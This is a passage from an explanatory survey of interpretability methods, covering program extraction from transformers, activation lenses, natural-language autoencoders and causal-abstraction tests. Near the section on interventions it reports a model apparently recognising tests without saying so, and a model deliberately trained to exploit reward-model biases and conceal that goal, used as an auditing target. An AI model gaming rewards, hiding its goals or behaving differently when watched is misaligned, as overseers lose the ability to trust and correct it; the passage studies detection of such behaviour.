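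None of this shows that trained transformers contain such programs. Weiss and colleagues wrote a program that counts, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur equally often. They then trained a transformer on both the right answers and the program's attention patterns, and it reached 99.9% accuracy with attention patterns much like the program's. They report that ordinary training only occasionally arrives at the same solution as their program.

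Later work linked RASP to length generalisation, a network's ability to handle longer inputs than those it was trained on. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) conjectures that if a short RASP-L program solves a task, a transformer trained on short inputs will also solve it on longer ones. RASP-L is a restricted version of RASP in which each position can use only itself and earlier positions. If the transformer generalises because it has learned the program, we should be able to extract the program from it.

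### Compiling programs into transformers

Compiling a program into a network is easier than extracting a program from one. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. It first represents the program as a graph of operations and computes which values each variable can take. It then translates every element-wise operation into an MLP and every select-aggregate pair into an attention head, assigns these parts to layers, and fills in the weight matrices. Each variable gets its own directions in the residual stream, orthogonal to those of every other variable.

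For the program above, the compiled transformer has a residual stream with 14 entries. Twelve encode the input, one holds is_x, and one holds the share. One MLP computes is_x, and one attention head takes the average. The model also has an attention module and an MLP that do nothing, because every layer must contain both.

We know exactly what a compiled transformer does, so we can check whether an extraction method gets the right answer. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC this way on transformers built to run known programs. But success on compiled models is weak evidence of success on trained ones, which don't separate their variables as cleanly. Tracr's models also lack layer normalisation, the rescaling step that ordinary transformers apply before each module. To make Tracr's models more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer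 dimensions. The compressed models dropped unnecessary features and stored less important ones in superposition.

### Decompiling a trained transformer

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) recovers programs from transformers trained in the ordinary way. The programs are written in D-RASP, a dialect of RASP in which `select` produces scores instead of yes-or-no marks and `aggregate` converts these scores into attention weights. The method has four steps.

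Layer normalisation divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries. This divisor depends on every entry, so we can't separate what each earlier part of the network contributed. Huang and colleagues replace the divisor with a learned constant, which makes the operation linear. The method fails if no choice of constants preserves the network's behaviour.

**Rewriting the network as a program.** The residual stream starts as the sum of a token vector and a position vector. With the divisor fixed, an attention head's match score is therefore a sum of four terms, which compare token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes a select line. The matrix for the token-token term is Eᵀ W_QK E, where E is the matrix of token vectors. It has one row and one column per vocabulary item, so a person can read it, whereas the entries of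 the residual stream have no obvious meaning. Each head then gets one aggregate line that averages tokens and another that averages positions. Huang and colleagues prove that repeating this layer by layer gives a program with exactly the same outputs as the network, provided the first step changed nothing.

**Prune by intervention.** The full program is far too long to read, so Huang and colleagues put a gate on each connection that either lets the signal through or replaces it with a learned constant. They train the gates to keep the predictions close to the original ones, measured by KL divergence, while leaving as few gates open as possible, much as in edge pruning. At this stage they also try to replace each MLP with several new ones that take one input each and are trained to reproduce the original network's outputs. Some lines of the program therefore describe these replacements rather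 than parts of the original network.

Huang and colleagues then try to replace each remaining matrix or function with a named primitive from a small library. For example, a matrix with ones on the diagonal becomes "key equals query", and if the ones are shifted by one place, it becomes "key is just before query". One primitive for MLPs keeps only the largest entry of a vector. If no primitive fits a matrix, they push its entries towards zero and whole numbers, and a person has to interpret the result.

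The unpruned program grows exponentially with depth because it has a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network. Suppose each layer has four heads. The first layer starts with two variables, token and position. Each head adds an averaged copy of both, which makes 2 + 4 × 2 = 10, and splitting the MLP adds one more for each, which makes 20. Every layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so the fourth layer starts with 2,000. Each select line compares a pair of variables, so the four heads in that layer need 4 × 2,000² = 16 million select lines. The whole four-layer program has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer network.

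Huang and colleagues prune in stages to avoid writing all this out. They first remove connections between whole components, then list and prune the remaining paths, and finally prune the pairs that each select compares. On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the one-layer and four-layer networks each ended up as a three-line program.

### What counts as a match

Huang and colleagues vary the penalty on open gates to get programs of different lengths, and keep the shortest one that matches the network on at least 90% of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the program and the network make the same prediction at every position scored in training. A single differing token in a sorted list of 100 numbers makes the whole input a mismatch, so the standard is stricter than matching 90% of tokens. The program is compared with the network's answer rather than the correct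 one, so a good program should also reproduce the network's mistakes.

A program can meet the 90% threshold and be wrong on one input in ten. Those errors could be random noise or a special case that the network handles by another mechanism, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. Huang and colleagues say they chose 90% by common sense. The final programs matched the network on 95% of inputs on average, and replacing parts with primitives didn't lower the score.

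### A recovered program

One network learned to recognise brackets nested at most four deep, with "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one. After each symbol, it has to output every symbol that could come next, including the end of the string. In simplified notation, the recovered program is:

```
shares  = aggregate(all positions so far, token)
scores  = f(shares)
logits  = scores
allowed = sigmoid(logits)
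```

The first line computes how much of the string so far consists of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start marker. The function f then applies three rules:

- "a" may follow if the share of a minus the share of b is less than four times the share of the start marker.
- "b" may follow if the share of a is larger than the share of b.
- The string may end if the two shares are equal.

Attention produces averages, not counts, but the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share can serve as a unit for counting. For example, after "aab" the shares are 1/4 for the start marker, 2/4 for a and 1/4 for b. The difference between a and b is 1/4, or one unit, so one bracket is still open. Either bracket can come next, but the string can't end yet. After "aaaa" the difference is four units, and the program rules out another "a".

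The method found the four lines automatically, but f is an MLP that matched no primitive in the library, so the three rules come from looking at its outputs on sample inputs. In the published programs, primitives replaced only 34% of the select operations, 30% of the matrices that produce the output scores, and 19% of the MLPs, so most of the programs are short but have lines that still need interpreting.

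The program for copying a string without repeated tokens consists entirely of primitives. Its two select-aggregate pairs perform the same functions as the two heads of the induction circuit described earlier, and the method recovered them without anyone looking for such a circuit. The program covers every input length with a single line, whereas a circuit for this task would need connections to every position where the relevant pair of tokens might be and would apply to only one length.

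### Which networks yield programs

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers, with at most four layers, on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they kept the network that did best on the longer inputs.

| Type of task | Generalised to longer inputs | Decompiled | Did not generalise | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic (11 tasks) | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
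| Formal languages (17 tasks) | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were binary addition, copying strings with repeated symbols, and deciding whether the number of 1s is even. The last is also the task on which automaton extraction from transformers failed. In the five formal languages where a network generalised but the method failed, linearising layer normalisation changed the network's behaviour too much. One was bracket nesting up to three deep, although the method worked for depths of two, four and twelve. A failure therefore doesn't show that the network has no short algorithm.

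The contrast also appears between two networks trained to copy strings without repeats. Both were perfect on short inputs. The two-layer network was 99% accurate on the longest inputs and yielded a program, while the four-layer network got none of the longest inputs right and didn't yield one.

Part of this contrast comes from the test. Programs had to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, where a network that doesn't generalise may behave erratically, and no short program can reproduce erratic answers. Huang and colleagues tested this on six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs and poor on long ones. Three of the six could be decompiled when the program only had to match on short inputs. For the other three, linearising layer normalisation still destroyed almost all agreement, so these networks seem to get their correct answers in a messier way.

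The correlation is also less consistent across training runs with different random starting values. In a comparison of ten runs per task, two runs on a task that interleaves three majority votes yielded programs although neither generalised. On the task of copying strings without repeated token pairs, three runs generalised but yielded no program. All ten runs on the most-frequent-character task gave the same program, even though their pruned circuits took seven different forms. Because a program leaves out where in the network each operation happens, it may be better than a circuit for comparing networks.

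This is good evidence that small transformers often learn short programs. It is stronger than the evidence from RASP and Tracr because it concerns the weights of ordinary trained networks. It doesn't extend to language models. The method assumes that a network adds a vector for each absolute position, which GPT-2 does but most newer models don't. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a short program could describe a whole language model, though the model might contain small programs for particular tasks. They haven't tested this.

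### From a recurrent network to Python

*Opening the AI black box* (2024) introduced MIPS, which extracts Python code from recurrent networks. Like automaton extraction, it first builds a table of how the network moves between states. It then tries to write the states as whole numbers or bits, and uses symbolic regression to find a formula to replace the table.

For the odd-or-even task, we can write the two states as 0 and 1. The table then has four entries:

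| State | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The formula *s* + *x* − 2*sx* reproduces all four, where *s* is the state and *x* is the input. An automaton would work just as well here, but a formula is much better when the state is a number. An automaton for a network that keeps a running total needs a separate state for every possible total, while the formula "add the input to the state" covers all of them.

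### Building a transformer that can be read as code

MIPS needs hidden states that it can write as whole numbers or bits, and the vectors in an ordinary transformer are much harder to separate into such values. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by changing the architecture. In its Discrete Transformer, the residual stream is a list of separate numbers, and each module appends a new number instead of adding its output to the existing ones. Attention heads can only copy a number from one position to another, and each small MLP reads just two numbers and returns one.

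Each module starts by reading a weighted mixture of the available numbers, and training gradually sharpens the weights until it reads a single number. Zhang and colleagues then check whether each attention head looks back a fixed distance or picks the largest or smallest value in a window, and fit a formula to each MLP. They combine these descriptions into a Python program by substituting backwards from the output.

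One network learned to output 1 when exactly one of the last two bits is 1. With *x* for the current bit and *y* for the previous one, the extracted code computes

v = 3.57(*y* − 0.41)(*x* − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56v + 0.17*x* + 0.17*y*

The last term combines two heads that both copy the previous bit. Multiplying out and allowing for rounding gives *x* + *y* − 2*xy*, the same formula as in the odd-or-even example. The raw code accurately records what the network computes, but we only recognise the rule after simplifying the code.

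The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS. Zhang and colleagues also extracted accurate formulas for five tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average and a damped oscillator, which MIPS can't handle. They left out tasks whose rule the standard operators can't express, such as recognising palindromes, so these figures don't show how often the method would work on tasks in general.

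The architecture also influences which algorithm the network learns. To find the larger of two numbers, the network normally used an MLP to compute the previous number plus ReLU(current − previous). When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, an attention head learned to select the larger number directly. This influence is useful for someone who wants a particular kind of program, but it means we can learn little from the code about how an ordinary transformer would do the task. Because attention copies from only one position at a time, a task that combines information from the whole input may need more layers as the input grows.

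### Fitting equations to parts of a network

Another option is to leave the network as it is and fit equations to one part of it. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) records that part's inputs and outputs and runs a genetic algorithm on them, which mutates and recombines formulas and keeps the most accurate one of each size. *SymTorch* then picks the formula at which the error falls by the largest proportion per added symbol, and can replace the original part of the network with that formula.

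The clearest successes are in physics. Tan and colleagues trained graph neural networks to predict how particles accelerate. In these networks, one MLP computes a message for every pair of particles, and the network adds up the messages that each particle receives. If the messages have as many entries as the force has dimensions, an accurate network's messages must be the true forces up to a linear transformation. For a force that falls with the square of the distance, the candidate formulas included:

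| Size of formula | Error |
|---|---|
| 14 | 0.0513 |
| 16 | 0.0260 |
| 18 | 0.0128 |
| 20 | 0.0125 |

The software selected the formula of size 18, since the next formula is hardly more accurate. Apart from constants, the selected formula is *m*(Δx + 0.59Δy)/*r*³, where *m* is the other particle's mass and Δx and Δy are the distances along each axis. Dividing a displacement by *r*³ gives the correct law, a force proportional to 1/*r*².

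Tan and colleagues tested four forces, each with two message entries. When they pruned the messages down to two entries during training, they recovered the right form for all eight entries, though some had a small extra constant or lacked one of the coordinates. With messages of 100 entries and no pruning, they recovered the right form for only four of the eight. As with the Discrete Transformer, extraction works much better when the architecture restricts each part of the network to one task.

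They also recovered solutions to three differential equations from networks trained on ten data points each. For heat spreading along a rod, the formula was sin(3.144*x)·exp(−1.981*t), which implies a diffusivity of 0.201, compared with the true value of 0.200. Training penalised the networks for violating the relevant differential equation, so they had supplied the law of heat flow in advance and recovered only a solution to it.

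A correct law can also be a poor description of the network. Tan and colleagues replaced an MLP that had learned the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic system, with fitted equations. The equations had almost twice the network's error on the original trajectory, but predicted the system better than the network when averaged over 200 new trajectories. So the equations must differ from what the MLP computes, even though they are more useful to a physicist. Someone who wants to understand the network should judge the equations by how well they match it, including where it is wrong.

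### Equations inside a language model

Tan and colleagues tried the same approach on the MLP layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each MLP's input has 1,536 numbers, too many for a formula search, so they first compressed the input to 32 numbers and the output to eight, using the directions along which the activations vary most. They then replaced the layer with eight equations.

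They measured the damage by the rise in perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss, from the original model's 10.79. The table shows the damage in two cases. In the first, the real MLP still runs but its input and output pass through the compressed form, so the damage comes from compression alone. In the second, equations also replace the MLP.

| Layers changed | Compression only | Compression and equations | Layers skipped |
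|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.451 | +0.444 | +0.565 |
| 4 | +2.955 | +2.547 | +3.815 |
| 7 | +10.059 | +6.375 | +9.262 |

For a single layer, the equations add no loss beyond that caused by compression. But this layer was one of the least important, and removing it altogether causes a loss of only 0.565. The equations therefore preserve only about a fifth of its contribution to the model's predictions. With seven layers, the equations do much better than the compressed MLPs they are supposed to imitate, so they can't be reproducing what those MLPs do.

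Tan and colleagues replaced the layers in order, starting with those where replacement did the least damage. Replacing other layers can do far more damage. In layer 1, compression raised perplexity by 4.8 and adding the equations raised it by 1,982. The aim was to make the model faster, and replacing one layer increased its speed by 2.4%. The method is also limited as a way of understanding the model, because the equations' variables are directions of high variance and needn't correspond to anything a person would recognise.

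### Rules and trees that imitate a network

We can also fit formulas to a whole network's answers without looking inside it. Tan and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's answers to arithmetic problems. For addition, multiplication and temperature conversion, the software's candidates included the correct formula, but it ranked formulas with extra terms higher. The extra terms may reflect systematic errors in the model's answers.

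Much of the rule extraction of the 1990s worked in a similar way, although some methods also used the weights of individual neurons. A typical method uses the trained network to label many inputs, then fits if-then rules or a decision tree to the labels. For a network that approves loans, the tree might first check the applicant's income and then any missed payments. In *Symbols and Neurons*, Stan reviewed 273 studies from 2017 to 2025 and found that rule sets and decision trees were still the most common form of symbolic explanation. A tree that agrees with the network on 99% of inputs may be a good guide to its decisions, but like an automaton extracted with L*, it describes only the network's answers and not its internal computation.

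## Having language models describe activations and weights

Most of the tools covered so far return vectors, graphs or formulas that a person still has to interpret. Other tools return ordinary words, as a ranked list or in whole sentences. These are easier to use, but a fluent description may reflect the describing model's priors rather than the network it describes.

### Reading a vector with the output layer

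The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes a vector *h* from an earlier layer and applies the rescaling step and output matrix W that a transformer normally applies only to its final vector:

logit lens(*h*) = softmax(W · norm(*h*))

The logit lens's top tokens are what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. The method requires no training, but it assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer. Suppose the unembedding matrix W maps a vector's first entry to "legs" and its second to "spider", but a middle layer stores "spider" in the first entry and later layers swap the two entries. The logit lens would then decode the middle-layer vector (1,0) as "legs", although it represents "spider".

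Anthropic's Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced, corrects for what the later layers do. It multiplies *h* by a matrix J before applying the output layer:

J = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(this layer, position *t*)

Each entry of J is the rate at which one entry of the final vector changes with a small change in one entry of the earlier vector. In the example, J is [0, 1; 1, 0], which turns (1,0) into (0,1), which W then maps to "spider". The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves the vector unchanged.

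The average covers every position *t*, every position *t*′ from *t* onwards, and 1,000 passages of text. Later positions are included because a model may represent a concept at one position and only output the word for it several words later. Averaging over passages separates the general tendency to output a word from its use in one context. In a question about legs, moving the activation towards "spider" might raise the score of "eight", while in a question about webs it might raise the score of "silk". Over many passages, these effects should shrink relative to the tendency to output "spider".

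An older method, the tuned lens, also fits a map for each layer, but trains it to match the model's final prediction. It predicts the output best, though it tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps.

The Anthropic researchers tested whether models use the concepts that the lens finds. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they swapped the activation's strengths along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar prompts, swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, so the effect probably didn't arise because the "spider" direction contained some of the answer "8".

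A word in the readout may still be irrelevant to the current task. When the model was given a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whatever the task. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the famous author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

The lens has one direction per token, so it has none for a concept such as photosynthesis that takes several tokens to write. Its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and sparse combinations of its directions never explain more than 10% of the variance in the activations. It doesn't solve the binding problem either, since it returns only a list of words.

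Evidence from other models is mixed. A commentary by Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open model, but *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens on that model. The small sample of 30 to 150 passages may not be the reason, since as few as ten were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat the logit lens on Sonnet 4.5.

In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented a refinement called the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates*. The original lens averages slopes from all positions with equal weight, although some are very noisy. The J++ lens groups similar activations at each layer, fits a separate Jacobian to each group, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the groups with poor readouts. It also changes how the slopes are computed, following *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*. The result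 is still one matrix per layer, and in Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests it showed intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens.

### Asking a model about an activation

A lens can return only single tokens. We can get phrases or answers by putting an activation into a language model's input and letting the model continue. Patchscopes does this without training. We run the target model on a text and save one vector, then run a second copy on a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and overwrite one of its activations with the saved vector.

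LatentQA instead trains the second model to answer questions about activations. The training examples come from conversations in which an instruction determines the answer. For instance, a user tells the assistant to bring up a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next reply, and the question is how the assistant will engage the user. Activation oracles extend this training to other tasks, such as reproducing the text before the activation.

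*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the describing model's answers depend on anything in the target model beyond its input. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency. In the baseline, the describing model received the original text and the question, but no activations.

| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
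|---|---|---|
| LatentQA training | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the baseline on average. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the input text from the activations, then had an ordinary language model answer the questions using the recovered text. On most question types, this approach did about as well as the LatentQA-trained model. The activations therefore contain enough of the input for a describing model to work out the answer by itself.

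Descriptions of a target model's activations can mislead when the describing model knows something the target doesn't. Suppose the target has read the name "Alice" but never learned which country Alice comes from. Its activations still encode the name, so a describing model that knows the country can give the right answer, which would look like evidence that the target knows it too. Li and colleagues tested such cases in controlled experiments and found that descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge. A correct answer to these questions is therefore not evidence that the target had retrieved the fact.

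### Rebuilding an activation from text

Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) address this problem by requiring the description to contain enough information to recover the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the target model. The verbaliser V turns an activation *h* into a text, and the reconstructor R, which has only the early layers, turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

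‖*h* − R(V(*h*))‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those that led to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the score is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the input text, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

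The objective doesn't require readable text. Without the summaries to start from, some runs drifted into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. When training began with the summaries, paraphrasing a description or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so the finished NLAs don't seem to rely on a hidden code.

A description can be readable and support good reconstruction but still be false. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether the description is correct. Suppose the verbaliser writes "mentions King Jungjong" for every text about Korean history, whether or not the king appears. The reconstructor can learn that this phrase stands for Korean history and still rebuild the activation well.

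*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text that says Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly says that someone's real name has come up, but gives it as "Kristopher Ellis" and then as two other names. Across the four open-model NLAs that Anthropic released, the input text contradicted or did not support 76 to 93% of the claims in the descriptions. Yet a language model given only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

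When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of unsupported claims stayed roughly constant in their NLAs. They also found that broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

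Part of the problem is that the objective rewards a description only for improving the reconstructor's single best guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the options, but left and right still average to zero, so the best guess does not improve. Lek and colleagues trained a reconstructor to model the full range of activations that fit a description. This kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

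These error rates compare descriptions with the input text, but a description can match the activation without matching the text. For example, a model reading about Korean history might represent a king whom the text never mentions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* therefore does not call an implausible description false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead judges each claim against the activation, and separates the jointly trained reconstructor's score from an independent reconstructor's. The independent reconstructor is a useful check because it can't have learned conventions specific to the verbaliser.

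### Interventions and known answers

A description is more convincing if it predicts what happens when we change the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 with the carrot-and-rabbit couplet from Lindsey and colleagues. The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. They replaced the rabbit-related words with mouse equivalents, rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and added a multiple of the difference between the two to the real activation. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, but the edit succeeded only about half the time.

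Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the edit may only have made the model more likely to say that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. When told that even numbers earn a reward and then asked for an odd number, the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common than adding a random vector did. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model uses, although the original behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt and didn't replicate on the public version of the model.

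They also used NLAs to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised it was being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, descriptions mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven of those 10 the model's output never mentioned one. The rate was 4% in a sample of ordinary coding sessions. Adding a direction for "this is a test" to the activations raised the rate in all six evaluations where they tried it, and subtracting the direction lowered it. The rate therefore changes as expected, but it isn't the probability that the model thinks it is being tested.

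The clearest case with a known answer is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers gave a hidden goal. They trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit those biases and conceal that it was doing so. AI agents with an NLA identified the cause of this behavior more often than agents without one, even with no access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

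This makes NLAs look useful for auditing, but the verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had also learned the contents of the fictional study. Some of the answer may have come from the verbaliser's weights rather than the activation. An NLA trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models, which suggests that the activation contributed too. Either source would reveal the hidden goal to an auditor, but a claim about what one activation represents needs evidence that the answer came from that activation.

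### Weights written out as text

Language models can also read another network's weights directly. In 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT printed the weights of small networks as rows of numbers and asked GPT-6 Astra what the networks did, how to repair them, and what weights a new network should have. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Kundu repeated the study in November with Claude Opus 5.5, setting the grading rules in advance. Most of the networks were different from those in the first study, so the table doesn't rank the two models.

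| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 4 of 4 games | 3 of 4 games (14 of 20 attempts) |
| Name the language a small text model learned | 6 of 6 attempts | "English" in all 15 attempts |
| Find that model's copying heads | Exact in all 3 models | Included the right head in 15 of 15 attempts |
| Pick the sycophantic one of two models | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |
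| Repair a failing control network | Success rate of 100% | 0% to 100%, and 0% to 85.6% |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B on a maths test | 7.9% to 48.1% | 6.7% to 58.1% |

Kundu included several controls to detect answers that didn't come from the weights. Claude correctly identified all ten untrained networks as untrained, so it doesn't invent a purpose for every set of numbers. But its answers about training data were mostly guesses. The three text models had learned Python, romanised Japanese and English, and Claude answered "English" for all of them. In 47 of 56 runs on simple control tasks, it named the standard benchmark that matched the network's number of inputs and outputs. It did better on copying heads, which it could find by multiplying weight matrices in Python.

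The repairs worked, but every repaired control network implements a solution found in textbooks. In one task, an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley, and the standard rule is to accelerate in whichever direction the car is already moving. Claude may have recognised the task and written the known solution into the network without understanding why the original network failed.

The improvement in maths has a similar explanation. Qwen3.5-0.8B often repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. After running the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems, Claude rescaled the final layer, which makes the choice of tokens more random, and adjusted the scores of "Wait" and the token that ends the model's reasoning. The rescaling alone raised the score to about 21%. Astra instead traced the repetition to a direction that two MLP layers write, and removed that direction. This comes closer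 to explaining the fault, but Takehi and colleagues reported no controls.

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers, without any tools. Most conditions had only one run. Claude could do local calculations, such as working out from one network's stored statistics that training had stopped after about three steps. It also recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of images in ten classes, with about 90% confidence. But it also answered CIFAR-10 for networks trained on pictures of fast food, and CIFAR-10 was still its best guess, at 45% confidence, after Ahmed shuffled the weights within each layer's arrays.

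The most informative control reordered a CIFAR-10 network's outputs without changing what the network had learned. Claude still used the weights to correctly group outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which were now the four vehicle classes. But it named the outputs from its memory of the dataset's usual order, so it called output 2 "bird" when it was now "airplane".

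## Testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm

We can test whether a network carries out an algorithm by changing one of the algorithm's variables, making the matching change inside the network, and checking whether both then give the same answer. If the two outputs agree for every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

### Swapping one variable

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. It might compute *a* + *b* first and then add *c*, or compute *b* + *c* first and then add *a*. Both algorithms always give the right sum, so we can't tell from the network's ordinary answers which one it uses.

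An interchange intervention can test whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. It is activation patching with a precise prediction for every pair of inputs. We run the network on a source input, (4,5,9), and copy the activation that we think holds the intermediate sum into a run on a base input, (1,2,3).

| What the activation holds | Copied from the source | Added from the base | Output |
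|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 4 + 5 = 9 | 3 | 12 |
| *b* + *c* | 5 + 9 = 14 | 1 | 15 |
| The whole sum | 18 | Nothing | 18 |
| Nothing the network uses | – | – | 6 |

Some pairs of inputs are useless for this. With (4,5,6) as the source, both algorithms predict 12.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give the general condition. An alignment pairs each variable of the algorithm with a part of the network, and a function τ translates the network's states into values of the variables. For every input *x* and every intervention I, the two sides of this equation must match:

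τ(network on *x* after I) = algorithm on τ(*x*) after τ(I)

So intervening on the network and then translating has to give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm.

Nobody can test every intervention on a real network. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only values the model itself produces, as a swap does. A swap also doesn't require us to know how the network encodes the number 9, because it specifies where and how to intervene, not what each activation means, as *PLOT* (2026) points out.

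Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base–source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's. If 870 of 1,000 pairs match, the IIA is 0.87. For yes-or-no tasks, a meaningless swap can easily give an IIA of 0.5 or more.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes that IIA uses only the algorithm's final output, not its variables or how they connect. IIA is also an average, so an IIA of 0.9 could come from scattered errors or from the network handling one kind of input completely differently. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore looks for groups of inputs on which the abstraction holds without exception.

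### Learning where the variable is

Swapping individual neurons fails if the network spreads a variable over several of them. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that outputs "true" if both of its inputs are true. The inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 1 for true and 0 for false, and two hidden neurons hold a version of them rotated by 20 degrees:

*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂

*h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂

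The network outputs "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four possible inputs. Suppose we try to change the first input from false to true by copying *h*₁ from a run on (1,1), where it is 0.60, into a run on (0,1), where *h*₂ is 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the network still outputs "false", although the algorithm predicts "true".

The swap works if we first rotate the hidden vectors back by 20 degrees, so that their entries are *x*₁ and *x*₂. Copying the first entry and then reversing that rotation gives (0.60, 1.28). The entries sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

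Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation for larger networks:

1. Multiply the base and source activations by a matrix R, which can rotate or reflect vectors but doesn't change their lengths.
2. Replace the first *k* entries of the base vector with those of the source vector.
3. Undo R and let the network continue.
4. Adjust R by gradient descent to bring the output closer to the algorithm's prediction, keeping the network's weights fixed.

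The *k* swapped entries correspond to a *k*-dimensional subspace of activation space, which can cut across any number of neurons.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In the first hidden layer, the learned subspaces reached an IIA of 1.00 on the examples used to learn them, while the best groups of neurons found by brute-force search reached only 0.60. Another algorithm, which stores the first object and leaves everything else for the last step, stayed at about 0.5, which is chance.

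They also checked whether the subspace for "the first pair matches" contained a smaller subspace for the first object's identity. It didn't, so this network seems to store the relation itself.

They got a different result from a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". An algorithm with a variable for "the first word entails the second" reached an IIA of 1.00. But the subspace for this variable split almost perfectly into one part for each word, so BERT was storing the two words there rather than the relation between them. Similarly, if the adding network stored *a* and *b* separately and we copied both, the output would still be 12. So even a perfect IIA doesn't show that the network has already computed the variable at the point where we swap it.

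### A language model that compares prices

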